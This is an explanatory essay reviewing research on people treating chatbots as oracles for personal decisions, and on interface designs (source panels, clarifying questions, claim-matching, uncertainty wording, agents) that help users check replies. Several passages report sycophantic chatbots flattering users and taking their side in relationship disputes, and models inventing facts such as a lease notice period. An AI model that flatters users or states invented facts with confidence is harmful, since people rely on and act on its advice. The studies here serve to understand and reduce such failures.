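People didn't change their minds more with the acknowledged AI than with the supposed human. Those who made at least one oracle request shifted further on their decision than those who made none, but they may have been more undecided to begin with.

The evidence that replies matter comes from a three-week study, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026). Participants were randomly assigned to discuss personal topics every other day with one of three chatbots. The flattering one supported the user's views, the challenging one offered counterarguments, and the balanced one presented several perspectives without taking sides. All three had the same instructions about tone and format.

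Cheng and colleagues labeled the 95,405 messages from 1,015 participants. Oracle requests made up 5.4% of messages to the flattering chatbot, 5.5% to the challenging one and 4.4% to the balanced one. Whether the chatbot takes a side therefore seems to affect the share of oracle requests more than whether it agrees with the user. Participants increasingly asked the flattering chatbot for interpretations of themselves and others, and the challenging one for judgments.

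The random assignment makes this better evidence of a cause than the other results, but the effect is small. Participants sent an average of 94 messages, so a one-point difference is about one extra oracle request per person over three weeks.

### The argument about autonomy

Cheng and colleagues worry that oracle requests weaken autonomy, a person's capacity to live by their own judgment and values. Whether the tenant should move, they argue, depends on what the tenant cares about, on incomplete information and on circumstances that will change, so a good answer may need revising as the tenant learns more. A confident, specific reply removes the uncertainty at once and can end that learning and revising early. If this happens often enough, people may lose practice at judging for themselves. And if millions of people consult the same few models, the makers of those models gain influence over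 what people value.

Older oracles differed from chatbots in ways that may have protected the people who used them. The oracle at Delphi gave ambiguous answers, so visitors still had to interpret them. The result of a coin toss doesn't depend on what the person tossing it wants, and research that Cheng and colleagues cite found that people's feelings about the result reflect what they already preferred. A chatbot gives a clear answer, and it tends to agree with whatever the user seems to favor.

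In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) argue that each person has to discover their own values, so an AI that substitutes its own value judgments risks disempowering the user, even when the substitution is well intended. By "disempowered" they mean that someone has false beliefs about their situation, makes judgments that don't reflect their values, or acts against those values. An example of the last is a tenant who sends their landlord a harsh message that a chatbot wrote and that they would never have written themselves.

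They also accept that deferring to someone isn't disempowering in itself. Patients defer to doctors, and what matters is whether the result fits the patient's beliefs and values. This makes the problem hard to measure by counting requests. The tenant may ask "Should I move?", read "Yes," feel dismayed and realize they want to stay. The chatbot has then worked like the coin, but Cheng and colleagues' labels would still record an oracle request, because the labels describe how people ask and not what people do with the reply.

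Sharma and colleagues studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They found that 0.076% had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, and even fewer had severe potential for either of the other two problems. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three. Signs of actual harm were much rarer. In 0.018% of conversations, users seemed to have acted against their own values, and some regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted ("it wasn't me"). The true figure is probably higher, since people who regret taking advice have little reason to go back and tell the chatbot.

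### What happens after the advice

Cheng and colleagues did not measure harm, but Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) studied whether people follow a chatbot's advice. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* reports a randomized trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Most discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. The figure was still above 60% when the stakes were high.

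Despite this, people who discussed a problem reported slightly lower well-being than the control group just after the conversation, and similar well-being at the follow-up. The trial covered a single conversation, relied on self-reports and used a filter to replace harmful replies, although only 0.09% of the model's messages were potentially harmful.

Longer use of a flattering chatbot may make people slightly less satisfied with their social interactions. In Ibrahim and colleagues' study, people who used one for three weeks rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those who used a balanced chatbot. Users of the flattering chatbot spent no less time with other people.

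People can follow advice at high rates without following it blindly. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment in which few people adopted moral advice from an AI when its justification was bad. This is only partly reassuring, because current models can write a plausible justification for almost any recommendation.

### The case for direct advice

Anthropic thinks that talking to Claude should be like talking to a "brilliant friend" who speaks frankly. A friend who only listed considerations would be frustrating. Anthropic also found users who said they couldn't reach or afford a professional and had turned to Claude instead.

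A list of options also leaves the user with the hardest step, choosing among them. In the medical experiment by Bean and colleagues, participants chose among the chatbots' suggestions hardly better than chance. Someone with a sudden, severe headache needs a clear instruction to get emergency care. Personal decisions often include questions with clear answers too. Whether the tenant can afford two rents in March is arithmetic, and a model that has the figures should give the answer.

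Direct advice from chatbots can be good. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), experts ranked models' advice above the top-voted advice on Reddit, both overall and for effectiveness and warmth. Scientific American's *Please Don't Take Moral Advice from ChatGPT* argues against using chatbots this way, but cites a study in which people found models' answers to moral questions more trustworthy than those of Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the New York Times ethics column.

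As Ben Tappin argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, whether a chatbot's advice does harm also depends on what the user would have done without it. A chatbot that takes the tenant's side too readily may compare badly with a balanced one, but the tenant might otherwise have asked a friend who would also have taken their side, or asked nobody. Anthropic says it can't tell from transcripts whom users would have asked instead.

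But people may give high ratings partly because a chatbot agrees with them. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three chatbots, 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. Those who did were more likely to say it understood them best, while those who chose the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

This matters most in conversations about relationships. Anthropic found excessive agreement in 9% of guidance conversations overall but in 25% of those about relationships, where Claude sometimes agreed outright that the other person was in the wrong, with only the user's account to go on. A tenant who left out the lease could paste it in, but a user can't supply the other person's side of a quarrel. Direct advice is harder to defend when the answer depends on what someone else thinks than when the user can supply the facts that settle the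 question.

### Making replies less directive

OpenAI said in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that when a user asks a question such as "Should I break up with my boyfriend?", ChatGPT "shouldn't give you an answer" but should ask questions and weigh pros and cons.

Cheng and colleagues tried to get such replies by adding a sentence about the user's goal to the prompt. Telling the model that the user wanted to figure the matter out themselves made replies less directive, and telling it that the user wanted a fast answer made them more directive. When the researchers let models choose the goal, three leading commercial models selected a fast answer 49% to 58% of the time, and four small open models did so at most 8% of the time. A general instruction to consider the user's long-term goals had no significant effect.

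The other method was further training, which the researchers could apply only to the open models. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts a model's weights to make the preferred reply in each pair more likely. They trained on 6,821 pairs, each containing an original reply that had decided for the user and a preferred, less directive version written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. This worked about as well as the added sentence. With both methods, the least directive replies also got the lowest scores from an automated quality rater, partly because the retrained models asked more clarifying questions.

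People's preferences depended on what they were trying to do. In a further test, 198 people each compared ten pairs of replies from the open models before and after retraining. Those who simply chose the reply they preferred picked the less directive one 46% of the time, compared with 53% for those who imagined wanting to reason about the situation and reach their own interpretation.

Both figures are close to an even split, and the second is barely significant (p = 0.048). The p-values match a calculation that treats all 1,980 choices as independent, but each person made ten, so the real uncertainty is larger. People told to imagine working things out for themselves still chose the reply that did it for them nearly half the time.

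The 52 donors were similarly divided on how an AI should answer personal questions. Twenty-four wanted an equal balance of direction and support for their own thinking, 22 leaned toward reaching their own conclusion, and six leaned toward being told what to do. A single default can't suit all of them. The same person may also want different things at different times: one donor reported asking AI to make decisions when under stress, but preferring to work things out alone once life was calmer.

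Cheng and colleagues haven't tested whether less directive replies lead people to make fewer oracle requests over time, or to make decisions they are happier with. But the added sentence needs no retraining or change to the product, so a tenant who wants help thinking about the move can type it after the question.

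## Designs that show what the model is working from

A sentence that makes replies less directive helps only users who think to add it. Designers can instead build help into the product by giving users an obvious place to put the lease, having the model ask for missing details, or showing the evidence for an answer and how uncertain it is. Researchers have tested several of these changes, and some had unwelcome side effects.

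### A place for the text

HU Berlin's *LLM-supported development* describes a text editor, built at Humboldt University, that uses a language model without a chat interface. It has an input area, an output area and 12 buttons for tasks such as correcting, translating, summarizing and analyzing. Each button sends the input text to the model with a prompt the developers wrote in advance. The prompts include an instruction to return only the edited text. Users can add instructions to a button or type their own command. The editor keeps up to 15 past steps.

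A tenant who opens this editor sees an empty input area and buttons that act on text, which strongly suggests putting the lease in. The tenant pastes it and types "Copy out every clause about ending the tenancy early, word for word." The ninety-day clause appears in the output area. The lease is still in the input area, so the tenant can search it for "ninety" and confirm the quotation in a few seconds.

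The design doesn't rule out the original mistake. If the tenant types "When does my lease let me leave?" as a command and leaves the input area empty, the model can still produce "sixty days" from memory. The editor could prevent this by graying out its commands until there is some text, as a word processor does with "Cut." If the lease refers to an appendix that the tenant didn't paste, the ban on comments may also keep the model from pointing out that it's missing.

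There is little evidence that the editor works. The developers gave it to several people, dealt with their complaints mainly by adjusting the prompts, and report that people now use it for everyday tasks. They didn't compare it with a chatbot or count errors. They recommend it for quick, recurring jobs on short or medium-length texts, and think its advantage is that it works directly on texts, not that it avoids prompts. A proper trial would take far longer than the roughly three hours they spent building it.

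Other products keep the chat and put documents next to it. In Google's NotebookLM, the user uploads sources and the replies cite passages from them. A tenant asking about a lease can check the list of sources to see whether the lease is there, which an ordinary chat window can leave unclear. Some chatbots also have an editing pane beside the conversation, where the user and the model work on the same draft. A tenant writing to a landlord can then see which version of the letter the model will change.

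A file may appear on a list even if the model hasn't received every page, because software often passes on only the passages that seem relevant. A more exact display would list what the context window holds for the current reply, such as "Lease, clauses 3, 14 and 15. No housing law." The note about housing law might be the most useful part, since the tenant could see what the answer leaves out.

### Asking for what is missing

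A chatbot can also ask for information before it answers. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested how such clarifying questions affect what people do with the answer. They gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment or buying a smart lock. Each decision had three parts, each with a fixed requirement and a matter of taste. For example, the lock had to be installed within a week, but participants could prefer to install it themselves or have someone else do it.

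Half the participants got a recommendation straight away. The other half first answered two questions about their preferences, and the recommendation followed their answers. Everyone saw three recommendations: one met all the requirements, and the other two each broke one. For example, a recommended lock might be one that participants could install themselves but that would take two weeks to arrive. The requirements stayed on the screen, so participants could find the mistake by comparing the recommendation with them.

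| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing the reply | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a correct reply unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty reply unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Requested a change because of a preference | 19% | 11% |

People who answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also felt less need to double-check, although their general trust in the assistant wasn't significantly different.

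The questions don't seem to have made people worse at telling good replies from bad ones. The gap between the acceptance rates for good and bad replies was 22 points without questions and 24 with them. People accepted more of both, and some of this was reasonable, because the replies fitted their preferences better.

The experiment also fixed the number of faulty replies, so it left out the main benefit of asking questions, which is that the model can make fewer mistakes when it knows more. If a share e of replies is faulty without questions and a share f with them, the share that is both faulty and accepted is 0.39e without questions and 0.52f with them. Questions therefore reduce the number of accepted mistakes if they cut the share of faulty replies by more than a quarter. Asking for the lease would probably cut faulty replies to the notice question by much more than that, because without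 the lease the model can only guess. Asking whether the tenant prefers morning or afternoon viewings would not cut them enough.

The extra trust was also concentrated in the parts of the reply that the assistant had asked about. Among people who answered questions, 60% accepted a reply with a mistake in one of those parts, compared with 43% when the mistake was elsewhere. For example, a chatbot might ask the tenant, "Would you rather pay a fee or find a replacement tenant?" and then use the answer to write a plan that includes an invented notice period. The tenant may feel that this part is settled because they have just discussed it.

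Zheng and colleagues offer two explanations. The exchange may have made the subject feel settled, or people may have read paragraphs that matched their stated preference less closely. Their data can't separate the two, because a real clarifying question involves both an exchange and text that matches the user's preference. They suggest that products run extra checks on the parts of a reply that follow from such questions. The participants had nothing at stake, and they answered questions about taste. None of them had to find a document, which takes more effort than stating a preference but gives the model facts it would otherwise lack.

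### Tying claims to passages

Even when a reply links to a source, the reader has to find the sentence that supports each claim. The interface in *PaperTrail* helps with this. Software splits the model's answer and the source papers into single claims, and a model matches them. When the user clicks a claim in the answer, the matching claim and its evidence appear alongside. Relevant claims that the answer left out appear on red cards. If the source were a lease, a red card could show the footnote that limits the early termination clause, which a link to the clause might not show.

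The software that does the matching also makes mistakes. In a test on biomedical abstracts, it found 88% of the claims people had marked. On a second set of papers, where another model had written the reference claims, it found 62%.

The researchers compared this interface with one that linked sentences to the original passages, as many commercial products do. The 26 participants, scientists and engineers at NASA, each edited two drafts of about 300 words that a model had written about four papers on Mars missions. They used a different interface for each draft. The researchers measured reliance by how little people changed:

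reliance = 1 − (word edits between the draft and the final text) / (length of the longer text)

Average trust in the model was 4.22 out of 7 with ordinary links and 3.68 with the matched claims. But average reliance was almost the same, at 0.73 and 0.75, on a measure where an untouched draft scores 1.

The researchers suggest three reasons why lower trust didn't lead to more editing. Learning the new interface may have distracted people from the draft. The interface may have made the system as a whole seem more trustworthy, even as people came to doubt the model. Or it may have reassured some people and alarmed others, so the changes canceled out. They also point to time pressure. Participants had about 20 minutes per task, new questions took an average of 90 seconds to process, and more than half complained about time. One wrote that the short deadline had made them depend on the AI more.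 Participants also rated the new interface less usable (4.48, against 5.05 for ordinary links), and one found it cluttered on a small laptop.

Time pressure seems the most convincing of these explanations, because an interface can show someone that a claim is doubtful without giving them time to rewrite it. But part of the puzzle may come from measuring edits, since someone who checks every claim and finds them all sound has no reason to edit, and scores the same as someone who didn't check. One participant made no edits but spent the session asking questions to verify the answers. With only 26 people, the study was also likely to miss any change smaller than about half a standard deviation. The study therefore gives little reason to conclude that showing evidence can't change what people do.

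Plain links did affect decisions in a larger experiment. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people eight difficult yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from a fictional AI system called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Some answers included a paragraph of explanation, some included three links, some had both, and some had neither. Participants could open the links but weren't supposed to search for themselves. The table shows how often their final answers were correct:

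| Theta's reply | Theta was right | Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 22% |
| Answer and explanation | 78% | 17% |
| Answer and sources | 73% | 32% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 80% | 23% |

Explanations made people agree with Theta more often whether it was right or wrong, while sources made them agree more often when it was right and less often when it was wrong.

Giving links without explanations protected people best against wrong answers, but they did worse than with the full reply when Theta was right. If people responded the same way to a system that was right a fraction *a* of the time, their overall accuracy would be 0.73*a* + 0.32(1 − *a*) with sources alone and 0.80*a* + 0.23(1 − *a*) with both sources and explanations. Giving both leads to higher accuracy when *a* is above about 57%. For a system that is right 90% of the time, accuracy would be about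 69% with sources alone and 74% with both, while someone who accepted every answer would score 90%. A design that reduces overreliance can therefore lower overall accuracy if the system is usually right.

Participants opened at least one link in 26% of the cases where Theta supplied them, and 189 of the 308 never opened any. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. The people who clicked may have been more careful anyway, and they still usually got the answer wrong, although the links were real and relevant. Several participants also said that the mere presence of sources made an answer more credible.

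People also agreed less often with wrong explanations that contradicted themselves (70% of the time) than with consistent wrong ones (83%). One contradictory explanation stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. Only three of Theta's 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves, and the contradictions arose by chance, so other differences between the questions could explain the gap. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find contradictions and highlight them. This would help a tenant who received a reply that recommended sixty days' notice but quoted a clause requiring ninety.

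### Putting doubt into the reply

When a model has no source to show, it can still signal how likely its answer is to be right. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested two ways of wording this in *I'm Not Sure, But*. They asked 404 people eight medical questions and showed most of them answers from a fictional search engine that was wrong half the time. For one group, half the answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems." Another group saw an impersonal version, such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems." Participants could look things up anywhere they liked.

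People who saw the first-person wording agreed with the system less often and got more questions right than people who saw no expression of uncertainty. The impersonal wording had similar but weaker effects, which weren't statistically significant. This is some evidence for writing "I'm not sure," but it doesn't prove that first-person wording works better than impersonal wording, because the two effects may differ little even though only one was statistically significant.

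The researchers added expressions of doubt at random, to right and wrong answers alike. Accuracy still improved, apparently because people accepted fewer wrong answers. That is less surprising when half the answers are wrong and people can search for better ones. If a system is right nine times in ten, random expressions of doubt would mostly appear on correct answers and could easily do harm.

Small changes in phrasing can greatly affect how often people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it opened with "I'm not sure, maybe it's," 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's," 68% with "I'm fairly sure it's," and 96% with "I am certain it's." All the rates the paper lists are multiples of 4%, so each phrase probably had about 25 responses. With so few, the difference between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" could be chance, though the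 gap between 4% and 96% is too large for that. A designer can probably count on readers to distinguish about three levels of confidence.

Wording of this kind is useful only if it matches the model's real chance of being right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much readers can infer from an ordinary reply. Participants read a question and the model's explanation of its answer, then estimated the chance that the answer was correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's confidence, calculated from its token probabilities.

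The study used two measures. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and actual accuracy, and it was much larger for the readers than for the models. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random ratings would give 0.5 and perfect ones 1. The three models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o) scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while the 122 people who read their normal explanations scored 0.59 or 0.60. The token probabilities therefore helped identify doubtful answers, but most of that information didn't reach readers. Longer explanations made people more confident without making them any better at spotting wrong answers.

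In a second experiment, 179 other people read explanations that expressed low, medium or high confidence, regardless of the model's actual confidence. The researchers then selected the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence. They counted "I am not sure" as a match when that confidence was below one cutoff, "I am sure" when it was above a second, higher cutoff, and "I am somewhat sure" when it was in between. In the matching cases, people's estimates were closer to the model's real accuracy, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This only simulated a chatbot that matches its wording to its confidence, since nobody in the experiment used one.

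However, people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't know enough to replace it. When participants rejected the model's choice, their own answers were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. A tenant who reads "I'm not sure it's sixty days" is in a better position, because they can open the lease and check.

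A product could also show which part of a reply is doubtful. For *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) asked 192 people hard medical questions and showed them answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw no indication of uncertainty, another saw one score for the whole answer, a third saw a diagram that scored each step of the argument, and a fourth saw uncertain words shaded in red.

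The shaded words made people agree with the model more often. The diagram didn't, but people who saw it did fewer web searches and opened fewer links, as though they were relying on the scores instead of checking. The whole-answer score and the diagram both made people less confident in their own answers. None of the three displays reliably improved accuracy. The displays also differed in how they calculated and drew uncertainty, so the level of detail may not explain all the differences in results.

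Because of how they were calculated, the word scores could show high uncertainty when the model was only choosing between two correct phrasings. The software averaged the log probabilities of the tokens in a word, converted the result back to a probability and subtracted it from 1. For a word made of two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, this gives 1 − √(0.9 × 0.4), or 40% uncertainty. If a model is equally likely to write "sixty" days or "two" months, the word it picks gets a score of 50%, even though both phrasings give the same period. The red highlights on SUV measurements worked better, at least partly because the researchers had arranged for red to be a good sign of an error.

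### Teaching users what to supply

If people leave out the lease because they think a chatbot looks up answers, it might help to tell them how it works. Kim and colleagues found signs of this kind of misunderstanding when they watched 16 people use ChatGPT. Many, especially those who knew little about language models, thought its explanations described at least roughly how it had reached its answers. Three participants who knew a lot about the technology firmly rejected this. Such explanations often don't accurately describe how the model reached an answer, and users have no reliable way to tell whether they do.

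Correcting the belief may not change behavior, though. Kim and colleagues call for research on how a better understanding of language models affects reliance, but they didn't teach anyone about the models. Other evidence is also indirect, and it is mixed. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who knew AI terms didn't check more often, but they did better when the chatbot was wrong. The lawyer who headed his firm's AI subcommittee had more training than most users will get, and he still filed invented quotations.

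Halstead, Green and colleagues (2025), in *From keywords to semantics*, ran focus groups with 27 researchers and data staff about using language models to find datasets. Participants wanted training, ways to validate what a model found, and a page of search results so that they could choose a dataset themselves. Their answers were opinions about a tool they hadn't used, so they don't show what would help in practice.

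A lesson would probably work better if it gave users a specific instruction. "A chatbot predicts the next token" is accurate, but a tenant would need several more steps of reasoning to conclude that they should paste in the lease. The instruction "If the answer is in a document, attach the document" makes that reasoning unnecessary. A trial could show each sentence to a random third of participants and neither to the rest, then count how many in each group attached a lease saved on their desktop. Repeating the count a month later would test whether the effect lasts.

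### What chat does well

Chat has advantages over the designs that might replace it. Anyone who can send a text message can use a chatbot. By contrast, when Willison polled people about GPT-3, the most common answer was that they didn't know how to try it. Chat also handles requests that no designer foresaw. Subramonyam and colleagues give the example of rewriting an appliance's installation instructions so that a five-year-old could follow them. The Humboldt editor handles such requests with a custom command, which lets users type whatever its 12 buttons don't cover.

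The other advantage of chat is that users can ask follow-up questions. After finding the ninety-day clause, the tenant may want to know whether a friend could take over the lease, then ask for a letter to the landlord, then ask for a less stiff version. Each request takes one short message, and the lease stays available to the model unless the conversation grows too long. People also seem to use follow-ups to get what an answer left out. In the Theta experiment, participants wanted to ask something more 71% of the time when a correct answer came without explanation or sources, and 13% when it had both.

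Most of the repairs can work alongside a chat. *PaperTrail* has a chat in the middle, the draft on one side and the evidence on the other. It also offers a list of ready-made questions, which one participant said they couldn't have done the task without. Suggestions like these help people who don't know what to ask, and users can still type their own questions. The main drawback is the space this layout needs. Three panels are tight on a laptop and don't fit on a phone, where designers may have to put the list of sources behind a button that few people press.

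### When the software finds the text

An AI agent, a system that takes a series of actions by itself, can find the text so that the user doesn't have to supply it. If the tenant gives it access to their email and files, the agent can search for the lease, read it, look up the local law and reply. For a user who would never have thought to paste in the lease, this could help more than any lesson or button. It also makes treating the model as an oracle more reasonable, since the tenant types the same seven words and gets an answer based on the lease and the law.

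An agent that looks for the lease itself might choose the wrong document, such as last year's lease or an unsigned draft. Every quotation in its reply would then match the file, but the notice period could still be wrong. A tenant who pastes in a lease has at least chosen the document, while one who relies on an agent may never see which file it used.

The answer also rests on more material. The tenant could read one clause in a minute, but an agent may have drawn on a lease, forty emails and six web pages. Suppose its report makes 30 claims, three of them wrong, and the tenant has time to check five, picked at random. The chance that at least one of the wrong claims is among the five is

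1 − (25 × 24 × 23)/(30 × 29 × 28) ≈ 43%

so more often than not the tenant would find nothing amiss. Checking the claims that matter most would be a better use of the time, but the tenant has to know which ones those are.

A useful agent would keep its list of evidence short and put the decisive item first. For a tenant's notice date, that item is the lease's name and date and the notice clause, shown in the original file with the signature page close by. The list should come from the software's record of the files it opened, because a model's own account of how it reached an answer can be wrong. The tenant could then confirm in under a minute that this is the lease they signed and that it requires ninety days' notice.
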